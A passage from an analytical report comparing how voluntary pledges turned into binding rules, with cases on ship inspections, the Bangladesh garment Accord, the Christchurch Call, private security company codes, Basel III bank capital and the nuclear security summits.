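A 25% target can cover well over a quarter of ships, because ships usually visit several countries. If each country picked a quarter of its visitors at random, a ship calling at four countries would have a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% chance of at least one inspection, and one calling at eight would have a 90% chance. Sharing results should raise coverage further, since inspectors can skip ships that have just passed and inspect others instead.

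But the target was not legally binding, and countries had a reason to be lenient, because a port known for strict inspections could lose traffic to its neighbours.

In 1980 the European Commission proposed a binding alternative, a directive on port inspections, but the member governments did not adopt it, and the memorandum went ahead instead. The memorandum appears to have preempted the directive, although the directive might have failed anyway. Community legislation on shipping then needed a unanimous vote, so a single government could have blocked it. From 1987, the Council of Ministers could pass such laws by a qualified majority.

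Ministers did not use that power on inspections until after two more spills. The *Aegean Sea* ran aground in Spain on 3 December 1992 and the *Braer* in Shetland on 5 January 1993. On 25 January ministers called for more effective enforcement of international standards, and in June they asked the Commission for formal proposals on inspecting ships. The result was the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 95/21/EC* (1995). Its preamble does not name either ship, so the dates are the only evidence of a link, but a link is likely because ministers made their first call 20 days after the *Braer* ran aground.

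The preamble does give other reasons. More and more flag states were failing to enforce the standards, and some ships chose their ports to avoid proper checks. Common rules would also prevent distortions of competition between ports. The memorandum could reduce these problems but not solve them, because each authority remained free to do less than the others.

The directive kept much of the memorandum. It made the 25% target mandatory for each member state, and inspectors went on using the memorandum's database and report forms. The directive also required authorities to detain clearly hazardous ships, and to ban a ship from every port in the Community if it left without complying with the conditions for its repair. Owners gained a right of appeal and could claim compensation for an unjustified detention.

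Even with the law in place, inspections in the EU still depend on decisions that the memorandum's committee takes by consensus (EMSA's *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*). As of 2025, the memorandum's members had amended the text 46 times, and they now aim to inspect every highest-priority ship instead of a flat 25% of ships (Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*). The non-binding memorandum's committee therefore still works out much of the detail, and EU law requires member states to carry it out.

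### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. The clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh already had codes of conduct for their suppliers. Auditors had visited two of the building's factories under one such code, but the code did not cover structural safety.

Unions and labour groups had drafted a binding alternative to voluntary pledges after earlier factory fires. The American company PVH signed it in March 2012 and the German retailer Tchibo followed, but the agreement needed four companies to take effect. A fire at the Tazreen factory that November killed more than 110 workers, but no other company joined. Within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse, dozens of brands had signed a version of the agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

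The Accord was a five-year contract between brands and unions. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published their findings, and the factory had to make repairs by a deadline. Brands agreed to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. If a union thought a brand was breaking the agreement, it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives. Either side could appeal the committee's decision to an arbitrator, whose award was enforceable in the courts of the brand's home country.

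Several large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the legal liability and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. The Alliance also inspected factories, published the results and required its members to pay fees. But unions were not parties to its agreement, so they could not take a member to arbitration. The main sanction against a company was expulsion by the Alliance's board.

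| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 200, mostly European | Just under 30, mostly North American |
| Unions as parties | Yes | No |
| Factories covered | More than 1,600 | About 700 |
| Repairs reported complete in 2018 | About 85% | 93% |
| After 2018 | New agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Closed at the end of the year |

The repair rates are not evidence that enforceable contracts produced faster repairs, but they are a poor basis for comparing the two programmes. Each organisation reported on its own factories, and the Alliance's figure dates from several months later. Several hundred factories supplied members of both, so pressure from one programme could improve the other's results. Both programmes also cut off factories that refused to make repairs, which raised their average repair rates. If 90 factories have finished 95% of their repairs and ten have finished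 20%, the overall rate is 87.5%; removing the ten raises it to 95% with no further repairs.

In 2016 two global union federations used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers complete repairs on time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that they could hear the claims, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, and the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement. The unions won money they could not have demanded from a member of the Alliance, but two cases in five years are too few to show how much the threat of arbitration changed the behaviour of the other brands.

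A clearer difference is that the Accord lasted. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government opposed its staying in the country, and in June 2020 its local work passed to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners have seats alongside brands and unions. The brands' legally binding promises to the unions continued under a new International Accord in 2021. The International Accord (2026) announced in September 2026 that 300 brands had signed, the most of any version of the Accord. They buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

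The current agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more. But International Accord's *Annual Fee*, a notice to brands, described the 2027 fees for Bangladesh as subject to the renewal of a separate country agreement. The Pakistan programme should run until the end of 2029, according to Just Style. A fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed over 250 workers in September 2012, but the Accord did not reach Pakistan until 2023. Contracts spread to places where brands and unions agree to them, which are not necessarily the places where the danger is greatest or most recent.

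### How long each route took

In the table, a treaty counts as binding from the date it entered into force. The EU directive counts as binding from the date ministers adopted it, although governments had another year to put it into national law.

| Disaster | Route | Voluntary or draft text | Binding rule | Time from disaster | Another disaster first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, March 1967 | Treaty beside an industry scheme | TOVALOP, January 1969 | Liability treaty, June 1975 | 8 years | No |
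| *Amoco Cadiz*, March 1978 | Regional legislation | Paris Memorandum, January 1982 | EU directive, June 1995 | 17 years | Probably, two spills in 1992–93 |
| Rana Plaza, April 2013 | Private contract | Unions' draft, first signed in March 2012 | Accord, May 2013 | Under a month | Yes, counting from the fires that prompted the draft |

The contract was the quickest because its parties did not need a parliament's approval and those who objected could stay out. The option to stay out is also its main weakness, because a brand that does not sign has no duties under the Accord and may be able to buy more cheaply than one that does. The EU directive took longest, but it bound every member state, including any that would have preferred to inspect fewer ships.

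Starting from the disaster also makes the contract look better than it should. Workers had been dying in Bangladeshi factory fires for years before brands would sign anything enforceable, and only two companies signed up to the 2012 draft before a far larger disaster. Of the three, only the liability treaty did not need another disaster, perhaps because the British and French governments had themselves lost millions of dollars and negotiations had begun before the industry scheme existed.

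### Features that may have helped

The Paris Memorandum is the best evidence that precise wording makes a pledge easier to turn into law. EU ministers could make its 25% inspection target a legal duty without negotiating a new number. If the memorandum had only promised to "inspect ships adequately", they would still have had to agree on how many inspections that required.

Shared data helped make the case for the directive. Its preamble cites figures from the memorandum's annual reports and the Commission's statistics as grounds for inspecting certain types of ship more thoroughly. Shared data could not have helped make the case for the liability treaty in the same way, because ITOPF started its spill statistics programme only in 1974, five years after governments adopted the treaty.

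Governments or companies also wanted equal rules in both shipping cases. European governments did not want careless ports to take traffic from careful ones, and the oil companies preferred one international system to many national ones. The European directive shows what governments wanted, but not whether shipowners or ports also lobbied for equal rules.

Review dates have a more mixed record. TOVALOP's later supplement ran for three years at a time, which gave the industry regular occasions to ask whether the scheme was still needed. Each new version of the Accord needed new signatures, and the Accord's scope grew. But the Alliance's members used its end date to close the organisation, and the Paris Memorandum became law without having an end date.

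These features may help a pledge become binding, but they are not enough. The texts discussed here were chosen because they led to binding rules, and some texts with the same features did not. Agenda 21 was precise and supervised, yet it remains non-binding. The Alliance had detailed standards, published inspections and a fixed term, but no legislature or union made its commitments enforceable. The private security industry also has detailed rules that have not become a treaty.

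The Paris Memorandum offers a better test, because other regions copied it. Maritime authorities in the Asia-Pacific, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, west and central Africa, the Black Sea and the Gulf have adopted similar memoranda since 1992. These memoranda also include inspection commitments, exchange of results and a standing committee, but none has become regional law as the Paris Memorandum did. Those regions differ from Europe in wealth and administrative capacity, but they also lack a legislature that can bind member states by majority vote. Canada belongs to the Paris Memorandum and has the same inspection commitments and uses the same data as the European members, but it is outside the EU, so for Canada the memorandum is still a voluntary agreement.

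## Pledges made jointly by states and companies

Since the 2000s, states and companies have increasingly made pledges together, because some crises involve systems that governments do not run. A government can outlaw terrorist videos, but only the company that operates a website can stop someone from uploading one. A treaty binds only states, so it could reach that company only through national laws. In a joint text, such as the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity, governments and companies can each promise what is within their own power.

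This section compares a joint call on online terrorist content with two texts on private security companies, one by states and the other by the industry. The European Union soon had a binding law on online terrorist content, while the UN was still discussing private security companies in 2026.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the first 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook, HSToday reports. People had viewed the video about 4,000 times when Facebook removed it, according to Sharing4Good's *Christchurch Call*, and some had already saved and reposted it. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so the other 300,000 appeared on the site, at least briefly.

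Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*. The companies included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. According to Daily Trust's *10 countries agree to take steps to eliminate online extremism contents*, Ardern said the Call recognised that government regulation alone would not solve the problem, and she wanted to use the companies' technical knowledge.

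The text of the Christchurch Call describes its commitments as voluntary and divides them into three groups:

- Governments promise to counter the causes of violent extremism, enforce their existing laws and encourage responsible news coverage. They will also "consider appropriate action" against the spread of terrorist content, which may include regulation.
- Companies promise to prevent uploads of terrorist content, remove it immediately and permanently, let users appeal, and publish regular figures on what they remove. They will also act on the risks of livestreaming and review whether their algorithms steer users towards extremist content.
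- Governments and companies together promise to support research, help smaller platforms and develop a way to respond quickly after an attack.

The companies made more specific promises than the governments did. A government could keep its promise to consider regulation by discussing the idea and rejecting it. But the companies' promises also lack numbers and deadlines, and nobody has the authority to decide whether a company has kept them.

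The United States declined to join the Call in 2019. The White House said it supported the overall goals but was "not currently in a position to join", and it stressed freedom of speech. The large American platforms joined anyway, so the Call covered the most important companies without their home government's participation, which a treaty could not have done. The Biden administration joined in May 2021, adding that it would not take any step that violated the constitutional right to free speech.

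### Crisis protocols in later attacks

The promise of a rapid response was the easiest to test, because attackers went on filming themselves. An industry body called the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four large companies had founded in 2017, set up a protocol that works roughly as follows:

1. A member company or the forum's staff learn of an attack that the attacker or an accomplice has filmed.
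2. The forum checks whether the footage is spreading on members' services and, if it is, activates the protocol and alerts all members.
3. Members turn the footage into hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, and put them in a shared database.
4. Other members compare new uploads with the hashes and decide under their own rules whether to remove the matches.

Hashes let companies recognise a video without sending it to each other. Cropping or re-editing a copy may change its hash enough to avoid a match, so members have to keep adding hashes of new versions.

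The forum first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He broadcast the attack on Twitch, a streaming site that Amazon owns. Twitch said about five people watched it live and another 2,200 watched the recording in the half-hour before the company removed it.

On 14 May 2022 a gunman who had studied the Christchurch attack murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the shooting live on Twitch. Twitch ended the stream within two minutes of the first shots. Only 22 people had been watching, the *Washington Post* reported, but one copy on a smaller site, Streamable, drew more than three million views. A link to that copy stayed on Facebook for over ten hours, and users shared it 46,000 times.

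The response to the live broadcast was much faster than in 2019, but millions of people still saw the killings. Cutting off a stream does little good once one viewer has saved it, and blocking most copies may not be enough either. If people try to upload a video 1.5 million times, as they did after Christchurch, a filter that stops 99% of attempts still lets 15,000 through.

After investigating the Buffalo attack, New York's attorney general recommended binding rules in October 2022, including delays on livestreams. The following month Twitter, which had recently dismissed much of its staff, failed to detect reposted clips of the Christchurch attack. It removed them after New Zealand's government alerted it. Twitter was a founding supporter of the Christchurch Call, but the Call provided no penalty for such failures.

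It is hard to tell how much the Call contributed to the improvements, because the platforms also wanted to avoid bad publicity and stricter laws, and the hash database already existed. Companies promised measurable public reporting but did not agree on a common format. Removal counts are also ambiguous, since they can rise because detection has improved or because there is more terrorist content. New Zealand and France reviewed progress in 2021, but they had founded the Call, and they relied largely on supporters' accounts of their own work. Independent studies have compared members of Responsible Care with similar companies outside it, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the Call.

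The two governments handed the work to a non-profit organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation, in 2024. By then the Call's community had grown to more than 130 governments, companies and civil society groups, including the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which joined in 2023.

### The EU's regulation on terrorist content

The Call did not displace the EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which the European Commission had proposed in September 2018. The European Parliament had voted on its version in April 2019, a month before the Call. The two institutions and the member governments completed the law in April 2021, and it applied from 7 June 2022, about three weeks after the Buffalo attack.

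| | Christchurch Call | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that choose to join | All that host users' content and offer services in the EU |
| Deadline for removal | "Immediate", with no time limit | One hour after an official order |
| Who decides what to remove | Each company, under its own rules and the law | A national authority, subject to review by the courts |
| Public reporting | Regular, in no fixed format | Annual, with required contents |
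| Penalty | None | Fines, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failure |

The regulation would not have helped against the Buffalo stream, since Twitch acted long before any official could have issued an order. It is better suited to copies of the video. An authority could have ordered Facebook to take down a link that stayed up for ten hours, and Streamable would have had to obey such an order even without having made a pledge. The Commission reported that authorities in six member states had issued at least 349 orders by the end of 2023. Critics feared that a one-hour deadline would lead companies to delete lawful material, such as news footage, to be safe.

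A binding proposal existed in the EU before the Call, and it passed. Negotiators weakened it by dropping compulsory automatic filters, but Parliament had already voted against these before the Call, so the Call cannot have caused Parliament's opposition. No comparable proposal existed for a worldwide treaty.

The regulation's duties on removal, reporting and complaints are similar to the Call's, but the Commission had already put them in its 2018 draft, so the Call seems to have accompanied the law rather than prompted it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 overlaps with some of the Call's other content, since it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems. But the act only encourages crisis protocols, so these protocols, the part of the Call that companies use most visibly after an attack, are still voluntary.

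Binding law can also be faster than a joint call. Less than three weeks after the Christchurch attack, and well before the Paris meeting, Australia's parliament made it a crime for platforms to leave videos of extreme violence online. Technology companies complained that parliament had hardly consulted them.

### Nisour Square and the Montreux Document

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square, Baghdad, while working for the US State Department. They killed 17 Iraqi civilians, by the Iraqi government's count. Iraq could not prosecute them, because an order from the earlier occupation authority exempted foreign contractors from Iraqi law. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

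Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already begun talks with governments about such companies in 2006. The killings made the talks more urgent, and 17 states, including the United States, Iraq and China, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008. It lists 27 international obligations and 73 good practices, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*. The document distinguishes between the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. For example, a state that hires guards should check their past conduct and training.

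The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* stresses that the document is not a treaty and creates no new legal obligations. States already have the duties it lists, whether they support it or not. It was written partly to correct a belief that private military companies worked in a legal vacuum. Restating existing law could help a prosecutor or an official who writes contracts, but it could not close a real gap such as the guards' immunity in Iraq. The document's good practices go further than existing law, but they are only recommendations.

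Private military and security companies could not sign the Montreux Document, though two of their trade associations endorsed it. Tóth (2025) notes in *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies* that some participating states never passed laws on these companies. The document mainly reminded states of their existing duties, so this is a poor record.

### How customers gave the industry code force

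In November 2010, 58 security companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in Geneva, which they had developed with governments and civil society groups. The code turned the Montreux principles into instructions for companies. It allows guards to use firearms against people only in self-defence, to defend others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime that threatens life. It also requires companies to vet and train their staff, control their weapons, report incidents and handle complaints.

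Companies could sign the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers with little expense or effort, and about 700 had done so by 2013. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to oversee compliance. Members had to pay fees and accept monitoring and certification, and only about 135 companies, roughly a fifth of the signatories, joined at the start.

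A company obtained certification by having an independent auditor check it against a recognised management standard and then giving the association further information about its effect on human rights. The association can investigate complaints and suspend or expel a member. Its board has equal numbers of seats for governments, companies and civil society.

Expulsion matters mainly if customers care about it, as several large ones did. The US State Department announced in 2013 that bidders for its main contract to protect diplomats would have to belong to the association. The Defense Department instead required its contractors to meet an American management standard that drew on the Montreux Document and the code. The United Nations wrote the code into its rules for hiring armed guards. A company that broke the voluntary code could then lose business or breach a contract. Contracts had the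 same role in the tanker scheme and the Bangladesh Accord.

How much force this gives the code depends on a company's customers. If certification and compliance cost a company $200,000 a year and it earns 8% profit on its contracts, joining pays for itself if it secures at least $2.5 million of business a year. A company that guards embassies would easily pass that figure, but one that sells only to a mining firm or military government that never asks for certification has no such reason to join.

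Switzerland went further. Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code, and has forbidden them to take a direct part in hostilities. This is hardening in the strict sense, but it applies only to companies operating from one small country.

### A treaty still under discussion

The UN was already considering a binding convention when the companies signed their code. Earlier in 2010, its expert group on mercenaries had given the UN Human Rights Council a draft and recommended that governments negotiate a convention. On 1 October the Council voted 32 to 12 to set up an intergovernmental group to consider the idea, with the United States, Britain and France among those against. The group's mandate included "the option of elaborating a legally binding instrument", according to the Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental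 working group*.

That group produced no convention. The Council set up a new group in 2017, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2023) renewed its work for three years "without prejudging the nature" of the result. This wording lets opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one. It also means governments have spent years negotiating a text without agreeing whether it will bind them.

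The group held its seventh session from 27 to 30 April 2026 (United Nations, *Session Program*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, opened it by calling for an effective international framework (speech reposted in Isenberg, *High Commissioner Türk*, 2026). Delegates worked on a revised fifth draft whose legal form was still undecided. The group's mandate came up for renewal that autumn.

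The drafts are fairly ambitious. According to Tóth, the fourth would forbid states to hire companies to fight, take prisoners or interrogate detainees. It also covers state-owned companies, which the Montreux definition does not. Negotiators replaced the term "state functions" with "prohibited activities" because governments could not agree on which functions belong to the state. Privacy International complains in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* that the revised fifth draft neglects surveillance, now a large part of the business. The industry keeps changing as the talks go on, so the draft has to cover more.

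The pressure-relief reading fits this case better than it fit the Christchurch Call. A convention was proposed but stalled after the code appeared, and most of the content of both texts has become binding law only in places. As the reading predicts, several Western governments argued in the UN talks that states should carry out Montreux and support the code before considering a treaty.

But before the companies signed the code, the United States and Britain had already voted against even discussing a convention. They were home to many of the largest companies and were major customers, so they could have made a treaty ineffective by staying out. Tóth suspects that states are comfortable without binding rules. If he is right, the two texts gave governments a good argument against a treaty they were already reluctant to accept.

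The code's association told the sixth session that it welcomed the fourth draft as a basis for negotiation (ICoCA, 2025). Its members could gain from rules that also bound their competitors. The draft repeats duties listed in the Montreux Document, so some of a treaty's wording may yet come from that document.

### What joint calls can reach

Joint calls can, as their supporters say, reach companies whose governments decline to join, as the Christchurch Call did with the American platforms. They can also draw on expertise that officials lack, such as engineers' knowledge of which edited copies of known terrorist videos their sites' filters miss. Speed is a weaker argument for them. The Call took two months, but the industry code took more than three years from Nisour Square, and its certification system took even longer.

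Critics object that companies help to write their own duties and can leave out whatever would be expensive. The Christchurch Call fits this complaint because it sets no targets, although governments wrote even vaguer promises for themselves and may have been equally willing to avoid targets. The security code shows that a text drafted with companies can be precise, at least on matters such as when a guard may shoot. Defenders of joint pledges can add that a government remains free to legislate afterwards, as the EU did. This argument depends on the government being willing to legislate, and it fails for treaties that the same governments oppose.

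Companies that stay out are a more serious problem. The Christchurch attacker announced his plans on 8chan, a message board with no interest in joining anything like the Call. The Call's promise to share tools with smaller platforms may help those that lack resources but not those that welcome extremists. A law such as the EU's can at least require an unwilling company to act. Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine and several African countries, never joined the security association, and Russia does not support the Montreux Document. A treaty on security companies would probably not have restrained Wagner either, since Russia would have had to ratify and enforce it.

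Civil society groups have limited power in these joint pledges. Some complained about the process as soon as governments and companies adopted the Christchurch Call. The text gives them a role in offering expert advice, promoting transparency and helping users with appeals, but no vote and no way to enforce a promise. They later gained an advisory network, which can criticise supporters but not overrule them. In the security association, they hold a third of the board seats, which gives them a real say in which companies keep their certificates. If a guard shoots someone, the family can complain to the association but cannot count on it for compensation. They generally still need the company to pay voluntarily or a court that will hear the case.

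## Whether signatories keep non-binding promises

Governments and companies often keep promises that nobody can enforce. How often they do so is hard to establish, because "keeping a promise" can mean several things and signatories choose what to promise.

### Compliance, effect and result

Compliance means that signatories did what they promised, effect means that the promise changed their behavior, and result means that the harm it was meant to reduce fell. Suppose 50 countries promise to secure their stores of a dangerous material, and 45 do so. Compliance is 90%. If 40 of those 45 had paid for the work before signing, the pledge changed the behavior of only five. If those five together hold 1% of the material, the pledge has barely reduced the danger.

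Compliance does not show how much good a promise did. For years, the International Whaling Commission set catch limits so high that whale populations collapsed even where whalers kept to the limits. Conversely, a government that promises to halve its pollution and cuts it by 30% has broken its promise, but it might have cut only 5% without one.

Compliance is the easiest of the three to measure, since it only requires checking which promises were kept. In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) set a harder test, judging a commitment effective to the degree that it changes behaviour in ways that help to solve the problem.

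### Promising what is already planned

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of pledges is selection bias. A government that wants to look reliable will promise what it already intends to do. For example, a government considering ten safety measures might have a 95% chance of carrying out each of the four easy ones and a 30% chance of carrying out each of the six hard ones.

- If it pledges only the easy measures, it will keep about 95% of its promises, although the pledge changes nothing.
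- If it pledges all ten, and the pledge raises the chance for each hard measure to 50%, it will keep only 68% of its promises. But it will carry out 6.8 measures on average, compared with 5.6 if it had made no pledge.

The government with the worse record has achieved more. A high compliance rate is therefore ambiguous unless we know how difficult the promises were.

The same selection bias affects treaties. Environmental treaties with little enforcement have often had good compliance records, but Victor argues in *Enforcing International Law* that this evidence is misleading and does not apply to global warming. Selection can also make pledges look worse than they are, for example if the worst performers are the most eager to sign, as heavy polluters were with Responsible Care.

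Researchers can reduce selection bias by comparing signatories with similar outsiders, or by comparing easy and hard promises made by the same signatories. They can also study how signatories behave once monitoring stops. Assigning pledges at random would be better than any of these methods, but no government would accept it.

### How well treaties do

Even a pledge that changes little may be no less effective than a treaty. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) carried out the broadest review of whether treaties achieve their aims. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's impact and combined the estimates from the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

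Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance treaties the only exceptions. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. They therefore advise governments to consider enforcement mechanisms in these fields.

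The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with legal penalties and fines. A non-binding pledge can include naming and shaming. Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties work more through socialisation, in which governments adopt each other's norms, than through slow legal processes. Pledges could plausibly work this way too.

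The review has limits as a baseline. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, so the 224 studies would cover fewer than one in a thousand even if each examined a different treaty. Trade is also easier to measure than torture or the risk of war, which may partly explain why trade treaties appear to do better. States choose which treaties to join and which to give enforcement powers, so selection bias affects these studies too. Although the review does not compare treaties with pledges, it makes it unreasonable to assume that a treaty would have worked wherever a pledge failed.

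### Environmental promises that outdid treaties

Victor and colleagues found that non-binding environmental commitments were sometimes more ambitious than binding ones, and that governments sometimes implemented them better. Defenders of soft law would expect the greater ambition.

Progress under existing treaties on marine pollution was slow when ministers from the countries around the North Sea met in London in 1987. They issued a declaration promising to meet a clear and difficult target, which was to roughly halve the nutrients and toxic chemicals reaching vulnerable parts of the sea from 1985 levels by 1995. Most of the countries met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen.

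The states, the deadline and the legal form were the same for both nutrients, so they do not explain this difference. Much of the phosphorus came from detergents and sewage works, which a government can deal with through a few manufacturers and public utilities. Much of the nitrogen came from farms, and farmers are numerous and politically powerful. The comparison suggests that cost and the number of people who had to change strongly influenced compliance. It does not show how much phosphorus the countries would have cut without the declaration.

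Another non-binding scheme in Victor and colleagues' book covered trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. From 1989, importing countries could say which listed chemicals they did not want, and exporters were supposed to respect their decisions. Governments made the system binding in a 1998 treaty, after running it for nearly a decade.

Other non-binding texts have had little visible effect. In 2010 the WHO adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* describes interviews with informants in four high-income countries, eleven months and four years after adoption. Both times, most informants said the code had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation. The rich countries benefited from this recruitment, so they had little reason of their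 own to stop.

### Basel III and bank capital

The 2008 financial crisis led to a much more detailed non-binding text. Many banks had too little capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything, and governments had to rescue some of them. In December 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, published new standards known as Basel III. The committee's decisions have no legal force, and no parliament ratified the standards.

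The central rule concerns a ratio. Regulators multiply each of a bank's assets by a weight that reflects its risk, add up the results, and compare the total with the bank's capital. An invented bank could look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |
| Company loans | $30 billion | 100% | $30 billion |
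| Total | $100 billion | | $45 billion |

If the bank has $4 billion of common equity, the strongest form of capital, its ratio is 4 ÷ 45 = 8.9%. The minimum is 4.5%, and a 2.5% buffer brings the usual requirement to 7%. If the bank loses $1 billion on its company loans, the ratio falls to 3 ÷ 44 = 6.8%. The bank may keep operating, but it must restrict dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

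Large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, which gives them an incentive to produce low estimates. If this bank's model put its risk-weighted assets at $25 billion, its ratio would be 16%. The last part of Basel III, which the committee completed between 2017 and 2019, therefore sets a floor on these estimates. Once the floor applies in full, the model's total cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard one, or $32.6 billion here. The bank's ratio would then fall to 12.3% without any change in its business.

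### From Basel to national law

A Basel standard binds banks only after each country has put it into its own rules:

1. The committee agrees on a standard and a date by which its members should adopt it.
2. Each member writes the standard into law or regulation. The EU passes legislation, while the United States and Britain mostly rely on regulators who already have the power to set such rules.
3. Members report their progress, and the Basel Committee publishes it on a colour-coded dashboard.
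4. Supervisors from other countries compare the national rules with the standard and publish a graded report.

The Basel Committee gives banking rules one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2025 Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures received the second-highest, "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Poor grades carry no formal penalty, and the EU faced none in 2014 when reviewers rated its capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade.

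Countries often correct their rules to match international standards even though the standards are not legally binding. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that reviewers had identified 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III and regulators had addressed most of them. This is good evidence that peer review changes the details of rules, because the corrections came after reviewers named particular flaws.

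Members have been much less reliable about deadlines. The final package was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, already a year later than first planned. According to the Basel Committee, the revised credit risk rules and the floor were in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions in September 2025, and the revised rules on trading risks in less than 40%. Another Risk.net article, *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, found that only about a third of members had implemented everything.

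These percentages also make adoption look broader than it is. The committee's 28 jurisdictions include the EU and, separately, eight of its member countries, which share the same rules, so a single EU law can change the dashboard status of nine jurisdictions.

Most of the Basel III package has applied in the EU since 2025, and Britain issued its final rules in January 2026, according to *Basel III*, an overview by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. By March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or were about to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

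The United States is the most important late adopter. American regulators proposed a strict version of the rules in 2023, which banks fought hard. In March 2026 the regulators replaced it with a new proposal (R Street Institute, 2026, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*), which had no deadline for implementation (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

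The new American rules could bring the United States closer to compliance with Basel III while lowering the amount of capital its banks need, because existing American rules are stricter than Basel III in some respects. In March, Bowman said that this proposal and a related one would together reduce large banks' requirements "by a small amount" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital*). A dashboard that records only adoption would show progress but not the lower capital requirements.

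### Whether Basel III made banks safer

The average common equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. The Basel standards probably caused part of this increase, since they gave regulators a common target and made it harder for banks to threaten to move to countries with looser rules. But after 2008, investors and national regulators wanted banks to hold more capital anyway, and some countries set requirements well above Basel's.

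The effect of the capital rules is harder to judge than compliance with them. Banks came through the 2020 pandemic without a general crisis, but governments were also giving borrowers enormous support. Credit Suisse ended 2022 with a common equity ratio of 14.1%, about twice the 7% requirement, and still needed a rescue in March 2023 after customers withdrew their money. Its main problem was a loss of confidence, which the capital rules could not prevent.

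Although Basel III is not a treaty, it also fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that finance is one of the fields where agreements work. The subject of an agreement may matter more than its legal form. Banks need lenders and foreign regulators to trust them, and both can see a low capital ratio.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits dealt with the danger that terrorists might steal material for a nuclear bomb, a fear that had grown after the attacks of September 2001. President Barack Obama proposed them in 2009, and leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. In total, 53 countries took part.

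Each Nuclear Security Summit produced a cautious joint communiqué that every participant had to accept. Two other kinds of promise produced most of the practical results, as Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) explain in *The Nuclear Security Summit*. Organisers encouraged leaders to bring a "house gift", a specific action by their own country. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint promises on subjects such as smuggling. A gift basket needed no consensus, so a few willing countries could go further than the rest. Between three and 35 countries signed each one.

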